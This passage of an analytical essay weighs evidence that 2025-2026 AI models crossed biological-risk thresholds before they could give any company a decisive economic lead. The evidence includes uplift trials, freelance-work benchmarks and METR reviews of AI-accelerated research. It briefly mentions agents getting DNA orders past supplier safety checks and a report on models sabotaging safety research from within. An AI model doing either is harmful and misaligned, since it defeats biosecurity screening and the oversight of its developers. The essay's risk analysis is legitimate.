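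Neither company seems to have withdrawn its classifications since. In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, a slightly improved version of Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes both models as having the stronger protections "as a precautionary measure". The company didn't have to repeat the full set of tests, because its policy required them only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested.

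Anthropic replaced the policy that contained CBRN-3 in February 2026, and after that it made little practical difference whether Opus 4 had ever reached the threshold. Anthropic still applies ASL-3 protections to newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI added an unrelated section to its GPT-5 system card in April 2026, but the card still describes gpt-5-thinking as a model treated as High.

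Google later reversed a similar judgement. On 1 August, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that its new reasoning model had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fifteen experts from inside and outside the company had tested the model on attack scenarios. They estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches with some parts of an attack. Google couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level, at which it would significantly help people with few resources to cause mass casualties. It released the model with extra protections as a precaution.

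Three months later, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the critical level. Google had revised its framework in September, and its assessments now put more weight on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone. Google didn't make clear whether it had judged Deep Think by the old or the new definition, so the reversal may partly reflect a change in the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that did better than Deep Think on some laboratory questions, didn't reach even the early-warning level under the revised framework, but Google kept precautionary protections on it.

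## Whether the 2025 models gave novices dangerous help

The companies' decisions in 2025 are enough to establish the argument's first premise. The third premise, that nobody can responsibly publish the weights of a model above the threshold, depends much more on whether one of these models would have brought a novice closer to making a weapon. The models did very well on relevant written tests but made little difference in the one large laboratory trial.

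### Better than virologists on paper

The most striking evidence that the models were dangerous comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions are about troubleshooting complex virology experiments, and often include an image. SecureBio meant them to be practical and impossible to look up, and many depend on tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up at work and rarely write down. Expert virologists average 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, even with internet access.

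Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below the expert average to comfortably above it within a year. In SecureBio's tests, OpenAI's o3 and gpt-5-thinking scored nearly twice as high as the experts.

A high score on questions that specialists get wrong and search engines can't answer is stronger evidence that a model could help an attacker than a high score on a textbook quiz. The quiz score would mean little, since an attacker can read the textbook.

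Anthropic had other reasons for concern. In its planning trial, people with Opus 4 wrote better plans, with substantially fewer critical failures, than people with only the internet. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, so newer models seemed to have become meaningfully better at helping with such plans. Anthropic also argued that a model, unlike a website, can help someone through an unfamiliar process as problems come up. Materials have also become less of an obstacle, because synthetic DNA and standard laboratory kits are now cheaper and easier to get.

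The usual reply is that biology takes hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't teach. Anthropic tested this in a 2024 pilot study in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill is a weaker barrier than many people think. It could equally mean that novices need little help with basic protocols, which would leave a model little to add, and eight people are too few to settle the question.

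### Epoch AI's doubts

Three weeks after the release of Opus 4, two researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reviewed the biological testing of eight AI companies. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found that automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public question sets were saturated, meaning models already scored so high that the tests could hardly measure further progress.

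Ho and Berg thought the Virology Capabilities Test, which was not yet saturated, was much more informative than similar tests. One popular alternative requires models to find errors that its designers inserted into published protocols, although a real attacker could read the correct version. But Ho and Berg were reluctant to infer uplift even from the virology test, because it also consists of questions.

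Ho and Berg also complained that outsiders couldn't tell what the planning trial measured, because Anthropic had published neither its marking scheme nor the reasoning behind its limits. They pointed out that nobody could reach the 5× limit unless plans could score more than 100%, and Anthropic hadn't stated the maximum score. They accepted that some secrecy about biological tests is sensible, but publishing the maximum score seems unlikely to help a terrorist.

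Other companies had published even less. Ho and Berg found no biological test results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers that July, listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. So the direct evidence about novices came largely from that one small trial.

The companies' tests also didn't deal properly with sceptics' two main objections, that novices would still need physical skill, the part of tacit knowledge that people learn only by doing, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought both objections had some force but might be overstated. Virologists don't seem to rank physical skill above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

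Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, and that Anthropic was still largely justified in adding its protections. These conclusions are consistent, because a precaution only requires a plausible danger. But they were judging the protections around a closed model, not a decision to withhold weights.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

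By September 2025 Anthropic, through the Frontier Model Forum, was sponsoring a much larger laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The Forum and Sentinel Bio funded the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

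The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Opus 4 was available from the first day and GPT-5 from its release on 7 August, so the trial tested two of the models the companies had treated as above their thresholds.

Five tasks, all using harmless materials, together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The main outcome was whether someone completed the middle three tasks. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did.

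| Outcome | Difference with AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
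| Producing a virus (core) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

A 95% interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval here includes no effect, which is a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain each of those results.

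Some of the secondary results were more favourable to AI. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. That evidence is weakened because the researchers compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons. They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. So the models probably helped people to get started and to get further, but they didn't help more people to finish.

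The models helped least with assembling DNA. They often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents, and novices couldn't tell. People in the AI group ordered their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture. Over the weeks, the AI group came to find the models less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

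Neither side had expected the results for hands-on skill. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture without a teacher, although it is supposed to depend on a trained eye and careful technique. The group found it much harder to assemble DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and reagents. So the models failed at a problem of information, which they might be expected to solve.

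### How much the null result excludes

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. Both groups fell far short, which left the trial with little statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, that chance would have been only about 36%. *BioTIER* (2026), a later paper on how models refuse dangerous biological requests, also cites the high failure rate in both groups as a limit on the trial's power.

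The trial's designers expected 21.6 more successes per hundred people in the AI group than in the internet group, which would have roughly doubled the success rate. The trial rules out a difference that large at the usual level of confidence, because the confidence interval ends at 6.9 more successes per hundred. It does not rule out a doubling, which is well within the interval for the ratio. Even if 10 people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, twice as many as in the internet group, the result would not have been statistically significant. To detect a doubling from 6.6% reliably, a trial would need around 350 people in each group.

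Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 times, or about two more successes per hundred novices from a baseline of 6.6%.

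Anthropic had treated an uplift of up to 2.8× as acceptable in its planning trial, and 2.62 is slightly below that. The comparison is loose because the planning trial scored written plans, while the 2.62 figure is for completing laboratory work. Still, if Anthropic had applied the same limit to the laboratory results, it might well have judged these models acceptable.

A real attack would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. Participants had a free, fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to acquire materials in secret. They did the tasks separately, and some were simpler than their real equivalents. But they had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and were not supposed to study at home or ask anyone for help, while the attackers Anthropic had in mind had funding and up to a year. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

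Given the trial's results, the 2025 models probably would not have made most novices competent in a virology laboratory. The trial does not rule out that the models could have doubled a novice's small chance of success, and that increase could matter a great deal when the worst outcome is a pandemic.

### Later trials and classifications

Evidence from 2026 also shows that models help more with tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of digital biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. It suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and notice more mistakes. If that's right, studies of novices miss the people the models help most.

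Hands-on skill may also matter less if robots do the lab work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments and getting DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks. In a real laboratory, a robot running code written by OpenAI's o4-mini assembled DNA correctly. Participants in the Boston trial also had access to o4-mini, so some of their trouble may have come from how they used the models. A novice who could hand the whole job to an agent and a robot might do considerably better.

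In the most recent novice trial, the AI developer Reflection gave people five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical flu virus, with no lab work. Some used its new model, Beam, and others used an existing model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but acknowledges that the sample was small and included a significant outlier. Comparing two models can show whether one helps more than the other, but showing that neither helps requires a group with no model.

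Anthropic's classifications have risen since 2025, but they provide little new information about novices. The company treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. It said the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

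In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2. It had teams, some of them experts, work on difficult scientific problems with the model for 16 hours. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was below CB-2. He wanted to know what result would have put it above CB-2, and doubted that this method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

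These tests measure whether a model can help experts. According to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic training, so it now concentrates on whether they can replace or speed up experts. The reviewers encourage Anthropic to run more trials with people. Without such trials, the claim that its newest models help novices is still partly an assumption carried over from 2025. The claim has become more plausible as the models have improved, but no published laboratory trial has tested it.

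The evidence about skilled users has changed more. Anthropic thinks that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it says nothing like that about its 2025 models. WDBO, an American radio station, reported that Anthropic later described Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 as "well below the threshold" for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Their safeguards were mainly meant to stop novices. So if the 2025 models were dangerous, it was mainly because of what they could do for novices, but the laboratory trial found that they hardly helped novices.

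Cases of actual misuse also point towards skilled users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The biological cases included scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it found, so they are a poor guide to how often novices attempt such misuse.

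### If the alarm was false

The 2025 models probably gave novices a lot of help with planning and answering questions, but only modest help with laboratory work. The alarm was therefore more likely than not false, at least in the sense that none of these models would have brought a typical novice much closer to a working weapon. The evidence isn't strong enough to be confident about this.

A false alarm would mainly weaken the third premise, because a developer that withheld a model like Opus 4 would deprive people of a useful open model for little benefit. Anthropic couldn't have known this in May 2025, since the trial results came out nine months later. But a developer in that position could hold the weights back, pay for a large trial and release them if the result was reassuring.

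A null result from a trial of 153 people might justify loosening some filters, but it's weaker support for publishing the weights. The developer couldn't take them back, and people can go on improving the model after they download it, so a trial would have to be very convincing to justify publishing them.

If the alarm was false and no 2025 model was above the biological threshold, the first model above it may have come in 2026 or may not have come yet. Because later models are worth more economically, the gap between biological danger and economic power would then be smaller than the events of 2025 suggest.

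The fourth premise could still prove correct as a prediction. Developers may stop publishing their best models because they have classified them as dangerous, even if the classification is wrong.

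## What decisive economic advantage means and how far the 2025 models were from it

The argument's second premise is that the 2025 models were far from giving anyone a decisive economic advantage. Several companies had similar models and sold access to almost everyone, so nobody found out what one company could have done with sole access to such a model. The fact that no AI company took over the economy in 2025 therefore doesn't establish the premise.

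### What makes a lead decisive

The term "decisive economic advantage" adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. A decisive economic advantage is narrower, because its holder only has to out-produce its rivals by so much that they cannot recover, not defeat or govern them.

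Rivals can close most leads by hiring away staff, copying the product or taking a few months to build their own model. A lead lasts only if its holder can use it to improve faster than its rivals. An AI company would most plausibly do this by using its model to help build a better one, and that one to help build the next.

Commercial success doesn't require a lasting lead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025. OpenAI's revenue was growing at 3–4× a year and Anthropic's at 10×, even though the two were competing with each other. Todd thinks revenue probably understates the models' value to customers, because competition from open models keeps prices down.

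When a model helps people get more done in the same time, a developer that sells access to it passes much of this productivity gain on to its customers, some of whom may be its rivals. To turn the gain into an advantage over everyone else, the developer would have to keep the model to itself and give up the revenue from selling access.

A model can also give someone more power without making anyone much richer. If a government could use a model to read and sort all of its citizens' messages, it would have more power over them even if the country produced nothing extra.

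### A year alone with Claude Opus 4

Suppose Anthropic had kept Claude Opus 4 to itself from May 2025 and no rival had matched it until May 2026. This overstates Anthropic's actual lead, because OpenAI already had o3 and released GPT-5 within three months.

Anthropic could have used the model to do work that other firms needed people for, or to speed up its own research. If a company's research runs *s* times as fast as its rivals' for *t* months, the company gains (*s* − 1) × *t* months of progress on them. With a year's exclusive use of the model, a company would gain 1.2 months at 1.1 times its rivals' speed and a full year at twice their speed.

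Rivals could close a one-month lead through ordinary competition but might never close a one-year lead, especially if each new model made the leader's research even faster. How close Opus 4 came to giving Anthropic a decisive economic advantage therefore depends mostly on how much of Anthropic's own research it could do and how much paid work it could do for others.

### The companies' tests for automated research

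The documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI applied their biological thresholds in 2025 also reported tests of AI research ability. Anthropic said it ran these tests partly because automated research could speed up AI progress until the company's methods of managing risk no longer worked. It said automated research could also be an early sign of danger from "humans with access to disproportionate compute". This is close to the worry about concentrated power, since whoever has the most chips could run the most automated researchers.

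Anthropic tracked three levels. The lowest was a checkpoint, which a model reached if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The next was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely. At the highest, a model could dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI systems improve. Opus 4 came near the checkpoint but not the second level:

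| Test | Anthropic's limit | Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software problems that take an engineer over an hour | More than 21 of 42 | 16.6 |
| Removing near-duplicates from a file | 20% of attempts succeed | 32.6% |
| Making the training of a small language model faster | 4× | 2.99× |
| Getting a weaker model to do better at a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.625 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of test cases | 64% of basic cases, 9% of advanced ones |
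| Small research projects based on Anthropic's own work | 0.6 | 0.355 |
| Researchers who thought it could replace a junior colleague | Half | 0 of 4 |

The model was very good at a few narrow jobs. In its best run, it made one piece of low-level code about 73 times as fast, compared with about 16 times for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It did much worse at work that required managing a larger project.

The score on small research projects is less informative than it looks, because Anthropic suspected that Opus 4 had done worse than Sonnet 3.7 partly because the instructions were tuned for the older model. Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440, and both scores were far below 0.6. Anthropic surveyed only four people, all its own staff, and would have ruled the model out if their median estimate of its effect on productivity was below 3×, so a model that doubled a researcher's output could have been ruled out. Anthropic's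 conclusion that Opus 4 could not replace a junior researcher is therefore well supported, but it does not rule out a substantial productivity gain.

OpenAI calls the equivalent capability AI self-improvement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with their 2024 baseline. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent was no better than earlier models at software engineering and AI research. For example, it did about as well as o3 at reproducing published AI papers, even when it could search the web and find the papers' code.

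GPT-5 improved modestly on OpenAI's self-improvement tests but stayed below the High threshold. The most informative test used 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project for at least a day. The model had to find the cause of each problem from the code and experiment records. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking scored 2%, the highest of any model it tested.

METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5 and thought it unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. This is weak assurance about economic power, because a company would gain a great deal from researchers who were only twice as fast. METR also pointed out that discovering a serious risk of this kind at that stage would have been too late for the best precautions, since a company can use a model internally before releasing it. The same is true of an economic advantage, and a company that wanted one might never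 release the model.

### What outsiders measured

METR also estimated GPT-5's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate for gpt-5-thinking was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. An employee who failed at half of their two-hour assignments would need a lot of supervision, although a company could run thousands of copies of the model and check the results.

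A more direct test of economic value is to give models paid work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few cost over $10,000. AI agents got the same brief and files. Three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

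| Agent, October 2025 | Projects completed | Share of the projects' total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Each project is worth about 0.4 percentage points, so with scores this low the ranking of the agents means little. Every agent earned a smaller percentage of the total pay than the percentage of projects it completed, because the agents tended to complete the cheaper projects. About 46% of their submissions were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. A common fault was delivering an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

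The index understates the models' value in some ways. It gives no credit for half-finished work that a person could quickly correct, and it leaves out back-end programming, which was hard to judge on the testing website, although code was one of the things the models did best. But it also leaves out teamwork and dealing with clients, which would probably have been harder for them. Mazeika and colleagues cite other research in which models came close to human performance at writing, web search and administrative tasks. So in 2025 a model could help with many parts of a job but could rarely do all of it.

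In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial is weak evidence about Opus 4, and programmers who don't know a project well may benefit more. The gap between their estimates and their measured speed is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which AI companies' employees estimate their own productivity.

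If Opus 4 had been as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released four months later, it could have completed about one in fifty of these freelance projects without help. It might have made Anthropic's researchers somewhat faster. Even if it had made the company's research 1.5 times as fast over the hypothetical year, Anthropic would have gained six months. A speedup that large would be surprising from a model that no surveyed researcher thought could replace a junior colleague. Six months would be a valuable lead, but one that well-funded competitors could close.

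### The same measures in late 2026

By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had completed 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, up from 2.5% for the best agent thirteen months earlier, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. A company with the only model at Fable's level could do about two in five such projects without a freelancer, which would be a much more serious advantage than Opus 4 could have given it.

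In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Being able to complete many separate projects is evidently not enough to replace the staff of even a small research organisation.

Revenue has also grown faster. Todd estimated that the frontier companies' revenue was growing 8× a year in early 2026, mainly because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, had become a larger share of the total.

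The evidence about AI research is harder to interpret because Anthropic has changed its threshold. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's documents, a model crosses the newer threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. That is a much higher bar than replacing one entry-level researcher. A 2026 model could far exceed the level that Opus 4 failed to reach and still fall below the current threshold.

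Doubling the pace of progress is also harder than doubling productivity. If the pace rose with the square root of the amount of research work, doubling it would take four times as much work. Anthropic expects returns to diminish even more steeply, so it thinks a fourfold gain in productivity would not double the pace. Anthropic's automated research tasks had also stopped being useful tests, because Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, beat the best human results on all of them. The company therefore relied more on staff surveys and on measurements of its own progress.

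Anthropic has so far judged its models to be below the new threshold. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities, the level at which a model can help with known biological and chemical weapons. But it said the model was "not close to substituting for" the company's researchers. Anthropic later wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

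Outsiders have been less sure about the part of the threshold that concerns speed. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR said that the staff survey provided little evidence and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of the work.

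METR then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, with access to unpublished data and interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those estimates, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of a doubling. But the estimate of the total speedup ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the method, and fell to 1.4× when METR included other companies' models. Well-defined tasks may also be the ones on which AI is easiest to improve.

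These figures compare Anthropic with its own past, not with its competitors. If AI speeds up everyone's research equally, nobody gains a lead. But if only one company had the model, research at 1.8 times the usual speed would gain it nearly ten months on its competitors in a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's private view was apparently closer to METR's than its public view was. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of the August risk report said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version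 gave a central estimate just below two but said it "seems plausible" that the true figure was higher. The blogger Mowshowitz, who had agreed with Anthropic's biological assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, disagreed with its decision that the model was below the AI research threshold.

The dispute is difficult to settle from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The commercial reason is understandable, but the redactions mean the public has to take much of the case on trust.

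Anthropic seems to have required more certainty for the AI research threshold than for the biological one. It gave Opus 4 stronger protections in 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. In 2026 it thought a doubling of its research speed was plausible, but still described its models as below the AI research threshold. If it had applied the 2025 rule to both thresholds, it might have treated its July 2026 models as above both. So some of the apparent distance between biological danger and economic power comes from the company handling uncertainty differently in the two cases.

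The second premise is therefore much better supported for 2025 than for 2026. If the 2025 alarm about biological risk was false, the relevant evidence is the 2026 figures, not Opus 4's weak research results.

### Power without a decisive lead

A critic could accept all the evidence about 2025 and still object that models unable to finish a freelance project might already have helped a few people gain power over others.

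Coding is the most obvious example. A company with sole access to Opus 4 might have written software more cheaply than its competitors for a year and taken some of their customers. METR's trial with programmers suggests the gain could have been small or even negative for experts working on familiar code. It was probably larger elsewhere, since companies were quickly increasing their spending on these models. It seems possible that the software market would have changed noticeably, but competitors could have reversed the change once they got similar models.

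Hacking with AI models could cause a large shift in political power between states without any economic dominance. In the more serious of Anthropic's two levels of cyber threat, a model lets a state with few resources operate like the most capable government hacking groups. The 2025 models don't seem to have been good enough at hacking to do this. Anthropic judged that Opus 4 did not have catastrophically risky hacking abilities. Pattern Labs, a security company that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, found that the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges but none of the four hard ones, and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

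The objection is most convincing for surveillance. Sorting intercepted messages takes a huge number of small judgements, so the 2025 models' trouble with long projects would hardly have mattered. A security service that mainly wanted to know whom to watch could also have tolerated many mistakes. It would still have needed the messages and the police to act on the results, so such a model would mostly have strengthened governments that already had both. But publishing the weights would have been a poor remedy, because citizens can't use their own copy of a model to stop a government from reading their messages, and other governments could use theirs for surveillance.

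Persuasion is harder to assess. A sole holder could have produced unlimited political messages, each written for a particular reader, but it would still have needed people to see and believe them. Open models would be a more useful counterweight here, because opponents could use them to reply.

So the claim that the 2025 models were irrelevant to power is wrong, or at least unproven. The second premise holds only in a more limited form, which is that even a year's exclusive use of one of these models would not have put a company beyond its rivals' reach. That is enough to show that developers began to treat models as above their biological thresholds before any model could give a decisive economic advantage. It doesn't follow that open release would end before it had done any good, because an open model at the 2025 level could already have offset some of the advantages of exclusive access,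 especially in coding. The argument's conclusion also depends on most of the value of open models as a check on power coming later, from models that can do a large share of paid work or of AI research. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index makes that easier to believe.

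## Why the biological threshold was reached first and how long the gap may last

In 2025 companies began treating models as above their biological thresholds, before any model could have given its owner a lead that rivals couldn't close. Whether that order will last depends on what caused it. It came partly from what the models were good at, and partly from how companies define their thresholds and what they do when unsure whether a model has crossed one. Those practices might have produced the same order even with quite different models.

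### Advice and finished work

A model can cross a biological threshold just by giving good advice. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern help for people with basic training, who supply the labor, materials and persistence themselves. OpenAI assumes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an attacker would probably need repeated troubleshooting tailored to the problem across several steps. Chatbots were already good at answering difficult laboratory questions in 2025.

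A company needs finished work to out-produce its rivals, and small error rates compound over a long project. Suppose a project has 20 steps and nobody corrects the model's mistakes. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 36% of such projects, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 82%. Checking helps a lot, and models do so well at mathematics and code partly because that work can be checked automatically, unlike most office work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest models had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can verify every step.

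But an attack is also a long series of steps, and in the Boston laboratory trial the models' advice did not help more novices finish. The biological threshold was reached first partly because it requires a model only to help with a task, while the economic threshold requires a model to complete one. The 2025 models could not have made a weapon unaided, and they also helped many office workers. If companies had set a threshold for meaningfully helping a business, models would probably have passed it before the biological one.

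### One success or thousands

A catastrophe may take only one successful attacker. If *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a thousand people with a one-in-a-thousand chance each, that is 63%. Far fewer people than that may ever try, but developers still have good reason to set the biological threshold at a level where nearly everyone who uses the model for an attack would still fail. Commercial use requires much more reliability, since nobody would buy a model that completed one project in a thousand.

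Rare successes can be valuable in AI research, though, because failures there do little harm. A company can have a model try a thousand ideas for training the next model, test them automatically and keep the one that works. An attacker may spend weeks on each failed attempt and risk attracting attention. An unreliable model is therefore most likely to give its owner an advantage in AI research.

### How companies respond to doubt

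Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a similar rule requiring it to assume that a model gives its owner too much economic power until tests show otherwise.

Their AI research thresholds come closest, but they have a different purpose. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it could make AI harder for people to control. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability as a risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A gradual concentration of wealth would have difficulty meeting those criteria. There is no agreed way to measure a model's contribution to it, and it might become irreversible only after years of steps that each looked like ordinary business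 success.

In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic warned of "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" from fast progress in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons (quoted in Business Today's *AI that can replace entire research teams*, 2026). But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saw little in the policy that would bind the company, and thought its commitments didn't reflect the risks of automated research.

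Anthropic once acted before a model reached its AI research threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each later model, because it expected those models to come close to the threshold. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* (2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic examined whether the model might undermine the company from within, for example by tampering with safety research. It did not examine whether the model would make Anthropic too powerful, which a company is badly placed to judge about itself.

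### Fixed thresholds and relative leads

Whether a model crosses a biological threshold depends mostly on its own capabilities, so if five companies release equally capable models, all five models can cross it. (OpenAI and Anthropic did reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival released a similar model without them.) An economic advantage depends on what rivals have, so none of the five companies would have one over the others, however good their models were.

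With enough competition, models would reach the biological threshold first almost by definition. The lack of a dominant AI company in December 2026 is evidence about the number of strong competitors as well as about the models. Open-weight models are part of that competition, so if developers stopped publishing them, fewer rivals would keep any one company from pulling ahead, and economic dominance might come sooner.

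### Two imaginary models

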